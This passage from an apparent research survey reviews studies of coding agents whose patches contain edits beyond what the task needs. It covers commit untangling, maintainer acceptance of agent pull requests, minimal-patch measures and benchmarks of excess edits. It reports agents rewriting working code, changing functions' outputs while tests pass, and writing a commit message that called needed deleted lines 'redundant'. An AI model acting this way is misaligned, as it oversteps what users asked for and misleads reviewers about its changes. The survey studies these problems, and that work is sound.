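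Papers sometimes report accuracies above 90% on the same task by including unchanged statements, which are easy to get right. A method that handles 95 unchanged statements correctly but only three of five changed ones scores 98% on this measure and 60% on the stricter one, which counts only changed statements. By the stricter measure, even Atomizer puts 43% of changed statements in the wrong group, so it is too unreliable to use for deleting part of a patch without a person checking the result.

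*LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar approach, using language-model agents that consider both code dependencies and looser conceptual links.

Artificial mixtures of commits are also easier to untangle than real sequences of work. In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) took 800 sequences of consecutive commits from ten Python projects, each sequence by a single developer, and combined each into one patch. They scored how well a method recovered the original commits, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the result expected by chance. A simple clustering method scored 0.33 higher on matched artificial mixtures than on these real sequences. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, scored 0.46 on the real sequences. Lin and colleagues stress that the original commits are only one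 reasonable way to divide the work, so a lower score doesn't always mean the method made a mistake.

### Splitting a patch into commits that run

A sensible grouping of edits can still produce commits that break the program. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, illustrate this with a program that looks up its default storage system in a list. One edit replaces the list entry "local" with "sqlite", and another changes the default from "local" to "sqlite". If these edits are in separate commits, in either order, the program fails after the first commit because the default isn't in the list. A third edit, to the logging level, can safely have its own commit.

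Their method, RucTangle, has an agent propose an ordered series of commits, then applies them one at a time. After each commit, it checks that the testing program can find and load the project's tests. If this fails, RucTangle tries a different order, then lets the agent revise the plan up to twice. If that also fails, it merges neighbouring commits until the tests load. The tests don't have to pass, so a commit that meets this check may still contain a bug.

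Jiang and colleagues tried this on 131 patches that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 100 Python repositories. The last column shows how often the code ran after every commit in the series.

| Method | Average commits per patch | Every version runs |
|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 11.2 | 72.5% |
| One commit per hunk | 29.7 | 62.6% |
| Armchr, which combines dependencies with a language model | 6.5 | 79.4% |
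| Atomizer, adapted for Python | 7.5 | 73.8% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 100% |

RucTangle's perfect score is partly by design, since it merges commits until they run. Leaving the whole patch as one commit would also score 100%. More impressively, RucTangle still divided nearly every patch, with a median of eight commits.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the split helps with repairs. They collected 453 agent patches that had broken working tests and asked other agents to fix them. With RucTangle's commits and an automatic search for the commit that caused the failure, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 30.8% to 36.0% for Nemotron. Among four more models tested on 150 of the patches, two improved, one stayed the same and GPT-6-Luna's rate fell from 50.0% to 48.7%. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of the commits from that of the search.

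Commit messages can do harm. In one patch, an agent deleted line breaks that a program's help text needed, and the generated message called them "redundant". A repair agent found the deletion but kept doubting whether to reverse it, and ran out of steps without changing anything.

RucTangle keeps every edit from the original patch, so it doesn't remove collateral change. It may make unwanted edits easier to find and revert, but someone still has to decide which commits the user wanted.

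### Distance as a clue, and the developer's patch as a reference

Untangling research gives some support to the idea that stray edits tend to be far from the main change. Herzig and Zeller use distance as one signal, and Dias and colleagues found that sharing a class was one of the best predictors that two edits belong together. But real projects contain many exceptions. In 35.4% of the 800 sequences that Lin and colleagues studied, at least one file contained hunks from different commits, so edits in the same file often had different purposes. A single purpose also often required edits in several files, since 59.5% of the individual commits touched two or more.

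Nashid and colleagues counted hunks in Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs whose creators removed unrelated changes from the developer patches by hand. Almost half of the patches still have more than one hunk, so multiple hunks are weak evidence of tangling.

SWE-bench moves the developer's changes to test files out of the reference patch but doesn't untangle the rest. In Herbold and colleagues' data, about 42% of the non-test lines are ones that annotators agreed were part of the bug fix. This suggests that a reference patch might contain many other changes, though the data come from Java projects and the share could be quite different in SWE-bench's Python projects.

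Unrelated changes in the reference commit make agents look more restrained than they are. For example, a developer might change 20 lines, ten to fix a bug and ten to tidy comments. If an agent makes the same fix and adds ten lines of unnecessary input checks, dividing the agent's total by the developer's gives a ratio of 1, which suggests no excess. But the agent changed twice as many lines as the fix required. An agent that made only the ten-line fix would score 0.5, which wrongly suggests that its fix was incomplete.

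The same noise affects edit locality. If the developer tidied an unrelated function while fixing the bug, a measure that counts any edit inside the functions the developer changed as local will also count an agent's needless changes to that unrelated function as local.

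## Are larger changes more defective and harder to review?

On average, larger changes contain more bugs, and reviewers prefer smaller ones. Researchers found both patterns long before AI systems wrote patches, and Goel and colleagues cite both as reasons why unneeded changes are a problem. But most of the evidence comes from comparing changes made for different tasks, so we can infer little from it about the effects of making a patch larger than its task requires.

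### Size as a predictor of defects

*Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005) tested whether churn could predict where Windows Server 2003 would have the most defects, using data on more than 2,400 of its binaries (compiled files). The absolute amount of churn predicted defects per line poorly. Relative measures, such as changed lines as a share of a binary's size, worked much better, and a model based on them separated fault-prone binaries from the rest with 89% accuracy.

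A binary collects the work of many developers over months, so this result doesn't directly apply to a single patch. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013) predicted which individual changes would introduce defects in six open-source and five commercial projects. Their 14 measures included the number of files and directories a change touched, its entropy, and its added and deleted lines. Others described the change's purpose, the files' history and the developer's experience.

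Kamei and colleagues identified changes that introduced defects by tracing the lines edited in later bug fixes back to the changes that had last touched them. Their prediction model classified 68% of changes correctly and caught 64% of those that introduced defects. They also ranked changes by predicted risk relative to the effort of inspecting them. A team following this ranking would find 35% of the changes that introduced defects with 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change. These figures are for the whole model, so they don't show how much size and spread contribute on their own.

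Larger changes could have more defects even if the owner wanted every line. Suppose each changed line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a bug, whatever its purpose. A ten-line change would then contain a bug about 1% of the time, and a 500-line change about 39% of the time. Cutting the 500-line change to ten lines would avoid most of those bugs but also remove most of what the owner asked for.

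Larger tasks also tend to be harder. If the web shop asks for gift cards, a good patch might add 600 lines and change how the shop takes payments. That patch is more likely to cause trouble than the one-line discount fix, partly because payments are complicated. Kamei and colleagues compared changes that did different things, so their results can't show whether surplus lines cause defects. That would require comparing working patches for the same task, some with extra code and some without.

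The method of tracing defects may also make the link between change size and defects look stronger. A large change is the last to have touched many lines, so a later fix is more likely to edit one of them and be traced back to that change, even if it didn't cause the bug. Fixes mixed with unrelated edits add to the errors, as they do in counts of bugs per file.

Size can still help a team decide which patches to check first. A team with one hour for review may reasonably spend it on the 600-line patch. But a prediction based on size applies to the patch as a whole, and is not a reason to remove any particular line.

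### What makes a change hard to review

Rigby and Bird (2013), in *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices*, compared code review at several companies and open-source projects and found that most had settled on frequent, quick reviews of small changes despite their different cultures. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) describe an especially fast version in *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google*, using records of nine million reviewed changes. The median change modified 24 lines, and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. Developers waited a median of less than an hour for the first response to a small change and about five hours for a very large one. The whole review took a median of under four hours.

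Larger changes may wait longer because reviewers put them off until they have time, or send them to a colleague who knows the code better, so longer waits don't prove that each line takes more effort to review. Other studies have looked at the review itself. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones. At Microsoft, Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful review comments falls as a change touches more files, according to the literature survey in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026).

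*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied what Microsoft's developers wanted from reviews and what they got. Developers mostly expected reviews to find defects, but the reviews also spread knowledge of the code and produced alternative solutions. Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. A change's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to understand. A reviewer can understand the shop's renaming after reading a few of the 140 changed files, but might need to study the rest of the payment code to judge a three-line change there.

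Farrag measured one sign of this extra reading: how often reviewers mention existing code outside the patch. For example, after an agent edited documentation about evaluating tables of data, a reviewer recommended a different function, defined in a file that the patch didn't touch. Of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, 6.5% named existing code outside the patch. The real share is probably higher, because Farrag's software misses many such references. The odds of such a reference rose by about 35% with each tenfold increase in the repository's number of code files, although most of the rise seems to occur between small and mid-sized repositories. A footprint counts only the code that the patch changes, so it doesn't measure this part of the reviewer's work.

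### The effect of mixing changes, with size held constant

A large patch often does several things at once, so it's hard to tell whether reviewers struggle with its length or with the mix of changes. Di Biase and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two. They asked 28 people (12 software developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students) to review a refactoring and a new feature in JPacman, a Java version of an arcade game, with about 3,000 lines of code.

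Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received the same changes split into two pull requests. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, after balancing them for programming experience and knowledge of the game. Everyone first added three small features to JPacman, because reviewers normally know something about the code they review. They then worked on their own schedule in a virtual machine that recorded the screen.

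People who reviewed the changes separately reported fewer problems in code that was actually sound, and they looked up more of the surrounding code. However, they didn't find more real defects or better understand the reasons for the changes. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. By contrast, students in an earlier study by Tao and Kim (2015) did better on review tasks when the changes were untangled, and took a similar amount of time.

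False alarms matter because someone has to investigate each one. But the experiment doesn't support the common claim that mixed changes hide bugs from reviewers. It also provides little evidence about collateral change, since both the refactoring and the feature were legitimate work. When an agent adds something nobody asked for, the reviewer also has to look for a good reason for the change, which may not exist.

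### Would maintainers merge patches that pass the tests?

*Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. The pull requests covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

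The maintainers had to accept each patch or request changes, as they would in their normal work. They weren't told who had written the patches, and they didn't penalize them for missing tests. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed tests. Whitfill and colleagues had removed leftover debugging files from the patches, so this common cause of bloat couldn't affect the decisions.

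Reviewers can disagree about good code, so the maintainers also judged 47 of the original developer patches without knowing which patches those were. They accepted only about 68%, although the projects had merged all 47. Whitfill and colleagues treated that rate as the highest an agent could be expected to reach and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it.

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its patches on 24%, a gap of 36 percentage points. Dividing 24 by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing raises the merge rate to 35% and reduces the gap to 25 points. In the actual study, the average gap was 34.9 points before this correction and 24.2 points after it. Even with the correction, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

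The calculation assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. This seems reasonable, because a check of 27 issues found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. A more serious limitation is that the agents had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a review. Whitfill and colleagues think better prompting could fix many of the problems, and they don't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Newer models might also do better.

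For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't properly solve the issue, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch touches unrelated code and causes it to fail.
- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, for example, or doesn't follow the project's standards.

The category "breaks other code" is closest to collateral change, but it covers only changes that do visible damage. An unrequested edit that works would probably count under code quality, which also includes poor style and verbosity, so the categories can't show how many patches the maintainers rejected for containing too much. Whitfill and colleagues also don't report whether rejected patches were larger than accepted ones. Their study is good evidence that tests miss things maintainers care about, but it only weakly supports using a line count to catch them.

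### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Studies of real pull requests can be much larger than METR's, but they provide less information about the reasons for maintainers' decisions. Most use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Its curated subset contains 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Codex wrote 65% of these, so averages over this subset mostly describe Codex.

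*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared closed pull requests in this set with human ones from about the same period. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied only one agent, Claude Code, but made a closer comparison by matching each Claude Code pull request with a human one by the same author in the same project.

| | Agents, Pham and Ghaleb | Humans, Pham and Ghaleb | Claude Code, Watanabe and colleagues | Humans, Watanabe and colleagues |
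|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 31,268 | 6,135 | 567 | 567 |
| Median files changed | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Median lines | 90 changed | 88 changed | 48 added, 7 deleted | 24 added, 8 deleted |
| Merged | 76.8% | 82.8% | 83.8% | 91.0% |

In both studies, agents' pull requests are less likely to be merged than human ones, but only Claude Code's are noticeably larger. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, agents touch slightly fewer files than humans, and the small difference in lines could be due to chance. A general tendency to write oversized pull requests therefore can't explain the lower merge rate in that data.

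*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by humans and found that the human ones tended to touch more files and delete more lines. But it added up the changes in every commit of a pull request, so a line that a developer adds in one commit and removes in the next counts twice, although it doesn't appear in the final diff. Pull requests by humans typically have more commits, so this method may exaggerate their size.

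None of these comparisons holds the task constant, and agents are often given different tasks than humans. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, documentation and tests are the third and fourth most common tasks for agents, while humans do more maintenance and build work. The same developer may also give Claude Code the longer jobs and do the short ones by hand. Benchmark comparisons avoid this problem because agents and developers solve the same tasks.

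Claude Code's pull requests are also more likely than human ones to have several purposes. Watanabe and colleagues classified a sample of merged pull requests by hand and found more than one purpose in 39.9% of Claude Code's, compared with 12.2% of those by humans. However, the most common combinations were tests together with a feature, a refactoring or a bug fix. Herbold and colleagues called this kind of tangling benign in human commits, and it is necessary in projects that require tests.

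### Are larger pull requests merged less often?

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compares merged and unmerged pull requests in the curated AIDev set. Unmerged ones tended to be larger, but the difference was small. The paper measures it with Cliff's delta, which takes every possible pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request and subtracts the share in which the unmerged one is larger from the share in which the merged one is. Delta was −0.17 for changed lines, so the unmerged pull request was larger in about 58% of pairs if ties are rare, and −0.10 for changed files. Unmerged pull requests also tended to fail more automatic checks, and that difference was greater, at −0.24.

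The regression model from Ehsani and colleagues shows the same pattern, with each additional failed check associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. They write that each extra line lowers the odds by about 1%, but their coefficient for lines, −0.0000028, implies a drop of only about 0.3% per thousand lines. Even this smaller estimate is hard to interpret, because a few enormous pull requests can dominate a model that uses raw line counts.

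*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) used the logarithm of the line count, which reduces this problem, and accounted for which agent wrote the code and whether anyone reviewed it. Larger changes were still less likely to be merged. Farrag cites a study by Destefanis and colleagues that found the same relationship within each agent. Analyzing agents separately matters because Codex's merge rate is 82.6% and Copilot's is 43.0%, so if their changes also differ in size, the combined data could show a misleading pattern.

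The spread of a change may matter less than its length. In Pham and Ghaleb's model, neither the number of files nor the number of directories was significantly related to merging. Each additional commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging, but a difficult review may produce extra commits if the reviewer keeps asking for corrections before the maintainer gives up on the pull request.

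A merge is also weak evidence that anyone approved of the contents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests in the curated set were merged within six minutes of being opened. That is enough time to read a small diff, but a bot may have done the merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues showing that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40,214 pull requests, found that the submitter's characteristics influenced merging the most, for both agents and humans. So a trusted developer may merge an agent's patch, including its unwanted parts, with little resistance.

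### What do reviewers object to?

Rejections are no easier to interpret. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by agents, excluding any without human comments. Only 35.7% of the rejections involved a visible failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer saying the change didn't work. Another 31.2% involved workflow, such as a duplicate or stale pull request. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

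Maintainers rarely complain explicitly about size. Watanabe and colleagues examined 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests and found three that maintainers had closed for being too large. One maintainer wanted "smaller, more focused PRs to make reviews more manageable". However, 59 of the 92 had no explanation, and size could have played a part in some of those, since a maintainer who doesn't want to review a large change may not want to explain the rejection either.

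In a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, Ehsani and colleagues found that 38% received no meaningful human attention. About 24% were duplicates and 17% failed automatic checks. Only 4% fell under "unwanted feature", a category that includes excessive or unnecessary changes. In one example from this category, a reviewer wrote "This is a LOT to review" and asked for smaller pull requests. The reviewer objected to the size but didn't say that any of the code was unwanted, so the category mixes complaints about size with complaints about unwanted code.

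The difference matters because the remedies are different. A maintainer who finds the shop's 600-line gift card patch too long can ask for it in four parts and eventually merge all of them. Splitting the balatro-rs patch, which changed 16,881 lines to remove three, would only give the maintainer more pull requests to reject.

Larger changes are harder to review and merge even if every line is wanted. The code takes longer to read, and others may edit the same lines in the meantime. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset of merge conflicts in agents' pull requests, shows that larger pull requests are more likely to conflict with other changes to the project, which someone then has to reconcile. A large renaming that the owner asked for can cause a conflict as easily as an unrequested one.

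Reviewers can object to the content of a change of any size. Watanabe and colleagues describe a maintainer who rejected a pull request because it was badly extracted from existing code, contained invented material and new styling rules, and broke the user interface. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) examined 19,007 review comments on agents' code and found that 38.5% concerned what the code does, 10.3% concerned style, and another 10% asked to undo or abandon something. Some of these requests to undo or abandon work probably concern unwanted changes, but others may concern necessary changes that an agent made badly.

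When irrelevant code makes a patch longer, the reviewer has to deal with both the greater risk of defects and the harder review. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* that reviewers have to read generated code in full before they can decide to delete it.

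## How far is a patch from the smallest one that works?

To judge whether a patch is larger than its task requires, we need to compare it with a reference point for the same task, rather than with patches for other tasks. An obvious choice is the smallest patch that works. A patch usually "works" if an oracle, such as the task's tests, accepts the result. "Smallest" can mean at least three things, which Goel and colleagues distinguish.

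| Notion | Definition | Cost of finding it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | The patch with the fewest blocks of changes among all those the oracle accepts | A search through combinations of possible edits, which multiply exponentially | Impractical for a real repository |
| 1-minimal patch | A patch that the oracle rejects if any single block is removed | One oracle run per block to check a given patch | Several blocks may still be removable together |
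| Semantic minimum | The smallest change in the program's meaning that satisfies a specification | Writing the specification and solving it as a logic problem | Few projects have a specification |

The computation needed to find the global minimum grows quickly with the number of blocks. Twenty blocks have more than a million possible combinations, and even testing all of them would miss a smaller fix made of edits that nobody had proposed.

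The smallest patch that passes the tests can also be wrong. The correct fix for the web shop's lower-case bug inserts four tokens, `.upper()`, into the line `return code in ACTIVE_CODES`. Changing the line to `return True` takes only three token edits: one replacement and two deletions. If the shop's tests don't include an invalid code, this patch passes them, although it gives every customer a discount.

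The semantic minimum would avoid this mistake if someone wrote down what the function should do, for example that it accepts a code only if its upper-case form is on the list. DirectFix, a repair method by Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2015), looks for such a minimum with a MaxSMT solver, which finds a solution that meets a set of strict conditions and satisfies a set of flexible ones as far as possible. For a repair, the strict conditions can describe the correct results, and the flexible ones can be that each part of the original program stays the same. But if the tests are the only specification, the solver may find a repair that passes them and fails on other inputs, so `return True` is possible again.

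Goel and colleagues use 1-minimality because it is affordable. It depends on the tests just as much as the other two notions do.

### Delta debugging by hand

Checking whether a patch is 1-minimal takes one test run per block, but shrinking it until it is 1-minimal can take more. The standard method is delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) developed to simplify inputs that make a program fail. For a patch, it splits the blocks into two halves and tests each alone. If the oracle accepts a half, the method keeps that half and starts again. If the oracle accepts neither, the method splits the patch into smaller parts, tests each part alone, then tries leaving out one part at a time. It stops when each part is a single block and the oracle rejects the patch if any one block is removed.

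Suppose an agent fixes the shop's lower-case bug with a patch of four blocks:

1. Add a function `clean` that returns a code in upper case.
2. Log every code that a customer enters.
3. Make `is_valid` call `clean`.
4. Rename a local variable in the code for receipts.

| Blocks kept | Tests | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Fail | `is_valid` doesn't call `clean`, so the bug remains |
| 3 and 4 | Fail | `is_valid` calls a function that doesn't exist |
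| 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone | Fail all four times | No single block fixes the bug |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Fail | `clean` is missing again |
| 1, 3 and 4 | Pass | Block 2 can go |
| 1 and 4 | Fail | The bug remains |
| 1 and 3 | Pass | Block 4 can go |

Blocks 1 and 3 have each already failed alone, so the method stops after ten test runs. It has removed the log line and the new variable name, and the remaining patch is 1-minimal.

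Ten runs is a lot for four blocks, but the method saves more when a large patch contains little needed code. If only one of 64 blocks is needed, repeated halving finds it in at most 12 runs. In bad cases, the number of runs can grow with the square of the number of blocks.

The final patch is still not the smallest one that works. The developer's fix needs one block, because it calls `.upper()` directly. Delta debugging can only remove edits from the agent's patch, so it can't replace a roundabout solution with a simpler one.

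### Two traps in reverting one block at a time

Goel and colleagues restore each block before they revert the next. This takes fewer runs than delta debugging, but it can give the wrong answer when blocks depend on each other.

**Redundant blocks can all look unneeded.** Suppose the shop's checkout crashes when a customer leaves the discount field empty. An agent adds a check for a missing code to the checkout function, and an identical check to `is_valid`, which the checkout calls. Either check alone prevents the crash, so the tests still pass when only one is reverted, and both look unneeded. Deleting both would bring back the crash. Delta debugging avoids this because it keeps each successful removal before trying the next, though the order of removal determines which check survives.

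**Unneeded blocks can look needed when reverted one at a time.** Suppose the agent renames the function `print_receipt` to `render_receipt` for no good reason, and updates the only call to it. Reverting either change alone leaves the call using a name that doesn't exist, so the tests fail and both blocks look needed, although reverting them together would be harmless. A 1-minimal patch can therefore still contain blocks that the task doesn't need.

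Reverting each change separately gives a half-right answer when a patch adds an unneeded function and a call to it. Reverting the call does no harm, but reverting the function breaks the call, so the function looks needed.

The measured surplus also depends on block size. Goel and colleagues treat a new file as a single block, so a 300-line file counts as needed even if the tests use only ten of its lines. Smaller blocks would reveal more of the surplus but also produce more edits that work only in combination.

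### Planting a bug to know its smallest fix

Researchers can avoid searching for the smallest fix by breaking a working program themselves. If they change `<` to `<=` and the tests start to fail, changing it back is a single-token fix.

Zhu and colleagues did this for 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with solutions and tests. They put one or two bugs in each function, from a fixed list of types such as a reversed sort order, a flipped condition or an off-by-one list index. They kept a broken function only if it failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines, and the longest has 34. Half of the bugs can be fixed by editing one token, and 92% by editing at most two.

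Their main measure is the excess edit distance. It starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one version of the code into another. Zhu and colleagues divide this by the number of tokens in the longer version, which gives a distance $d$ between 0 and 1. For a broken function $C$, the known fix $G$ and a model's fix $M$, the excess is

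$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Suppose the function has 100 tokens and replacing one of them fixes the bug, so $d(G,C)$ is 1/100, or 0.01. A model replaces that token and also adds 40 tokens of input checks. Its fix has 140 tokens and differs from the broken version by 41 edits, so $d(M,C)$ is 41/140, or 0.29, and the excess is 0.28. A model that only replaced the faulty token would have an excess of 0.

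Because the score is divided by length, the same 40 extra tokens give an excess of only 0.10 in a function of 364 tokens, the longest in the benchmark. The division also makes the score rise more slowly as a fix grows. In the 100-token function, 200 extra tokens give 0.66, and 400 give 0.79.

Zhu and colleagues first strip out comments and formatting, so a model can't raise its score with long explanations in the code. They calculate the excess only for fixes that pass the tests, because a model that returned the broken function unchanged would otherwise get credit for changing nothing.

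A short fix can still make code harder to follow, so they also measure added cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity counts branches and loops, with nested ones weighted more heavily. An `if` adds 1, a loop inside it adds 2, and another `if` inside the loop adds 3. The added complexity is the model's fix's score minus the known fix's score.

### Do people agree with the measure?

Zhu and colleagues had three developers with five to ten years of experience compare 100 pairs of fixes. Both fixes in a pair repaired the same function and passed its tests. The developers didn't know which models had written the fixes or how they had scored. Excluding ties, most of the developers found the fix with the lower excess edit distance easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful to the original code in 96.9%. They favored the fix that added less cognitive complexity in only 72.7% of pairs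 for ease of review and 69.2% for faithfulness.

This strongly supports using the distance to rank two fixes of the same bug, but it doesn't show how high a score must be before a developer would object to the fix.

A fix can also score high because it solves the problem in a different but valid way. One person examined 100 high-scoring fixes and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid alternatives, but could not classify the other four. So if a team rejected every fix above a high limit, roughly one in six rejections would be a mistake.

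The known fix isn't always the smallest either. Undoing a planted bug is guaranteed to work, but a shorter change may also pass the tests. In a training experiment with another set of planted bugs, 8.5% of the models' correct repairs changed fewer tokens than undoing the bug would have.

Measuring excess in lines or in syntax trees gave similar results to measuring it in tokens, with a correlation of about 0.91 on the same repairs.

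### Which models edit too much?

Zhu and colleagues ran 20 models five times each on the function with the boundary error, the one to which GPT-5.4 added 60 lines. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. The task was the same, so the difference must come from the models.

The table shows results for some of the models on all 400 functions. Their instructions were to fix and complete each function, with no mention of the size of the edit. Pass rates are for the versions with reasoning, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

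| Model | Pass rate | Excess without reasoning | Excess with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 (minimal and high reasoning) | 71.3% | 0.40 | 0.44 |

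The average excess over all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting was 0.195. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.30, slightly more than the excess for the invented fix with 40 surplus tokens.

The models with the highest pass rates also edit the least, so a model doesn't have to rewrite a function to repair it. But pass rate is a poor substitute for measuring edits. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less than four percentage points apart in pass rate, yet GPT-5.5's excess is twice as high. All of these models have successors, which could behave differently.

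Reasoning has little effect on the excess for most of the models and increases it for some. It can also affect the two measures differently. GPT-5.5's fixes were equally long with and without reasoning, but reasoning raised their added complexity from 0.79 to 1.02.

Larger models don't consistently produce patches closer to the smallest one that works. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions generally repaired more functions, but the excess was 0.127 for the 32-billion version, up from 0.108 for the 14-billion version.

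The excess also varies with the type of bug. Mistakes in where a list slice begins or ends led to the largest excess, 0.35, although the models fixed 87% of them, the highest rate of any type listed. This suggests that difficulty alone doesn't cause large rewrites. Zhu and colleagues suspect that an off-by-one error looks like a sign of a deeper problem, such as unsafe indexing, and leads models to rewrite correct code.

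A short instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess for every model and setting, so some of the excess comes from what models assume the user wants.

### What the surplus consists of

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the worst over-edits into five kinds, and one fix can belong to several. These over-edits were 530 passing fixes by five models, each with an excess of at least 0.5. A second round of labelling covered all 8,195 passing fixes by these models. The last column uses labels from that round and shows the fixes with an excess above 0 but no more than 0.1.

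| Kind of over-edit | What the model does | Excess of at least 0.5 | Excess up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | Adds input checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | 13.8% |
| Data-flow rewrite | Solves the whole task again instead of repairing the code | 63.2% | 2.4% |
| Contract drift | Changes the function's outputs or side effects | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| Feature accretion | Adds extras, such as more elaborate plots | 23.6% | 4.5% |
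| Dependency fallback | Adds backup resources or hard-coded data | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Contract drift is the most worrying kind because it can break other programs. One function wrote each measurement of a computer's processor use on its own line of a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted bugs but also made the function collect the measurements and write them as one list. The tests passed, but a program that read the file line by line would probably fail.

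Contract drift is also the kind that is hardest to detect from patch size. Data-flow rewrites are almost absent from small over-edits and common in large ones, while contract drift is only about twice as common in large over-edits as in small ones. Because large over-edits are also much rarer, only about an eighth of the fixes with contract drift had an excess of 0.5 or more, and an alarm set at that level would miss the rest.

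These proportions are rough because contract drift is hard to identify. When Zhu and colleagues used five models to label the same fixes, agreement was lowest for contract drift.

### Giving credit for each necessary line

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also plants bugs but measures fixes differently. Language models wrote the bugs, because frontier models handled simple mechanical ones too easily in an early trial. The main collection, PDB-Single, has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs each, placed at least three lines apart. A second collection, PDB-Wild, has 484 programs with bugs that span several lines, including some in files from real repositories.

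If a bug changes three lines but restoring one of them is enough to pass the tests, the smallest fix is one line. Chai and colleagues therefore tried every partial repair of each multi-line bug and discarded the bug if any of them passed. A three-line bug has six partial repairs. The longest bugs span up to 30 lines and can have more than a billion, so for those they restored only one line at a time. This is the same compromise as using 1-minimality instead of the global minimum.

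The benchmark calculates two scores. Precision is the share of the model's edited lines that it needed, and recall is the share of the bugs that it fixed:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \cdot \min\left(n_i,\ |E_i| + \epsilon\right)$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i$$

Here $|\hat{E}|$ is the number of lines the model edited and $k$ is the number of bugs. For each bug $i$, $s_i$ is 1 if the model fixed it and 0 if not, $|E_i|$ is the length of the known fix, and $n_i$ is the smallest number of neighbouring lines from the model's own fix that can repair the bug. The tolerance $\epsilon$, which is two lines per bug in PDB-Single and one in PDB-Wild, lets a fix be slightly longer than the known one without a penalty.

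To find $s_i$, the benchmark software first matches the model's edits to the planted bugs. For each bug $i$, it then repairs all the other bugs with their known fixes, applies the model's edits for bug $i$ and runs the tests. A model can therefore get credit for fixing one bug even if it leaves another in the program.

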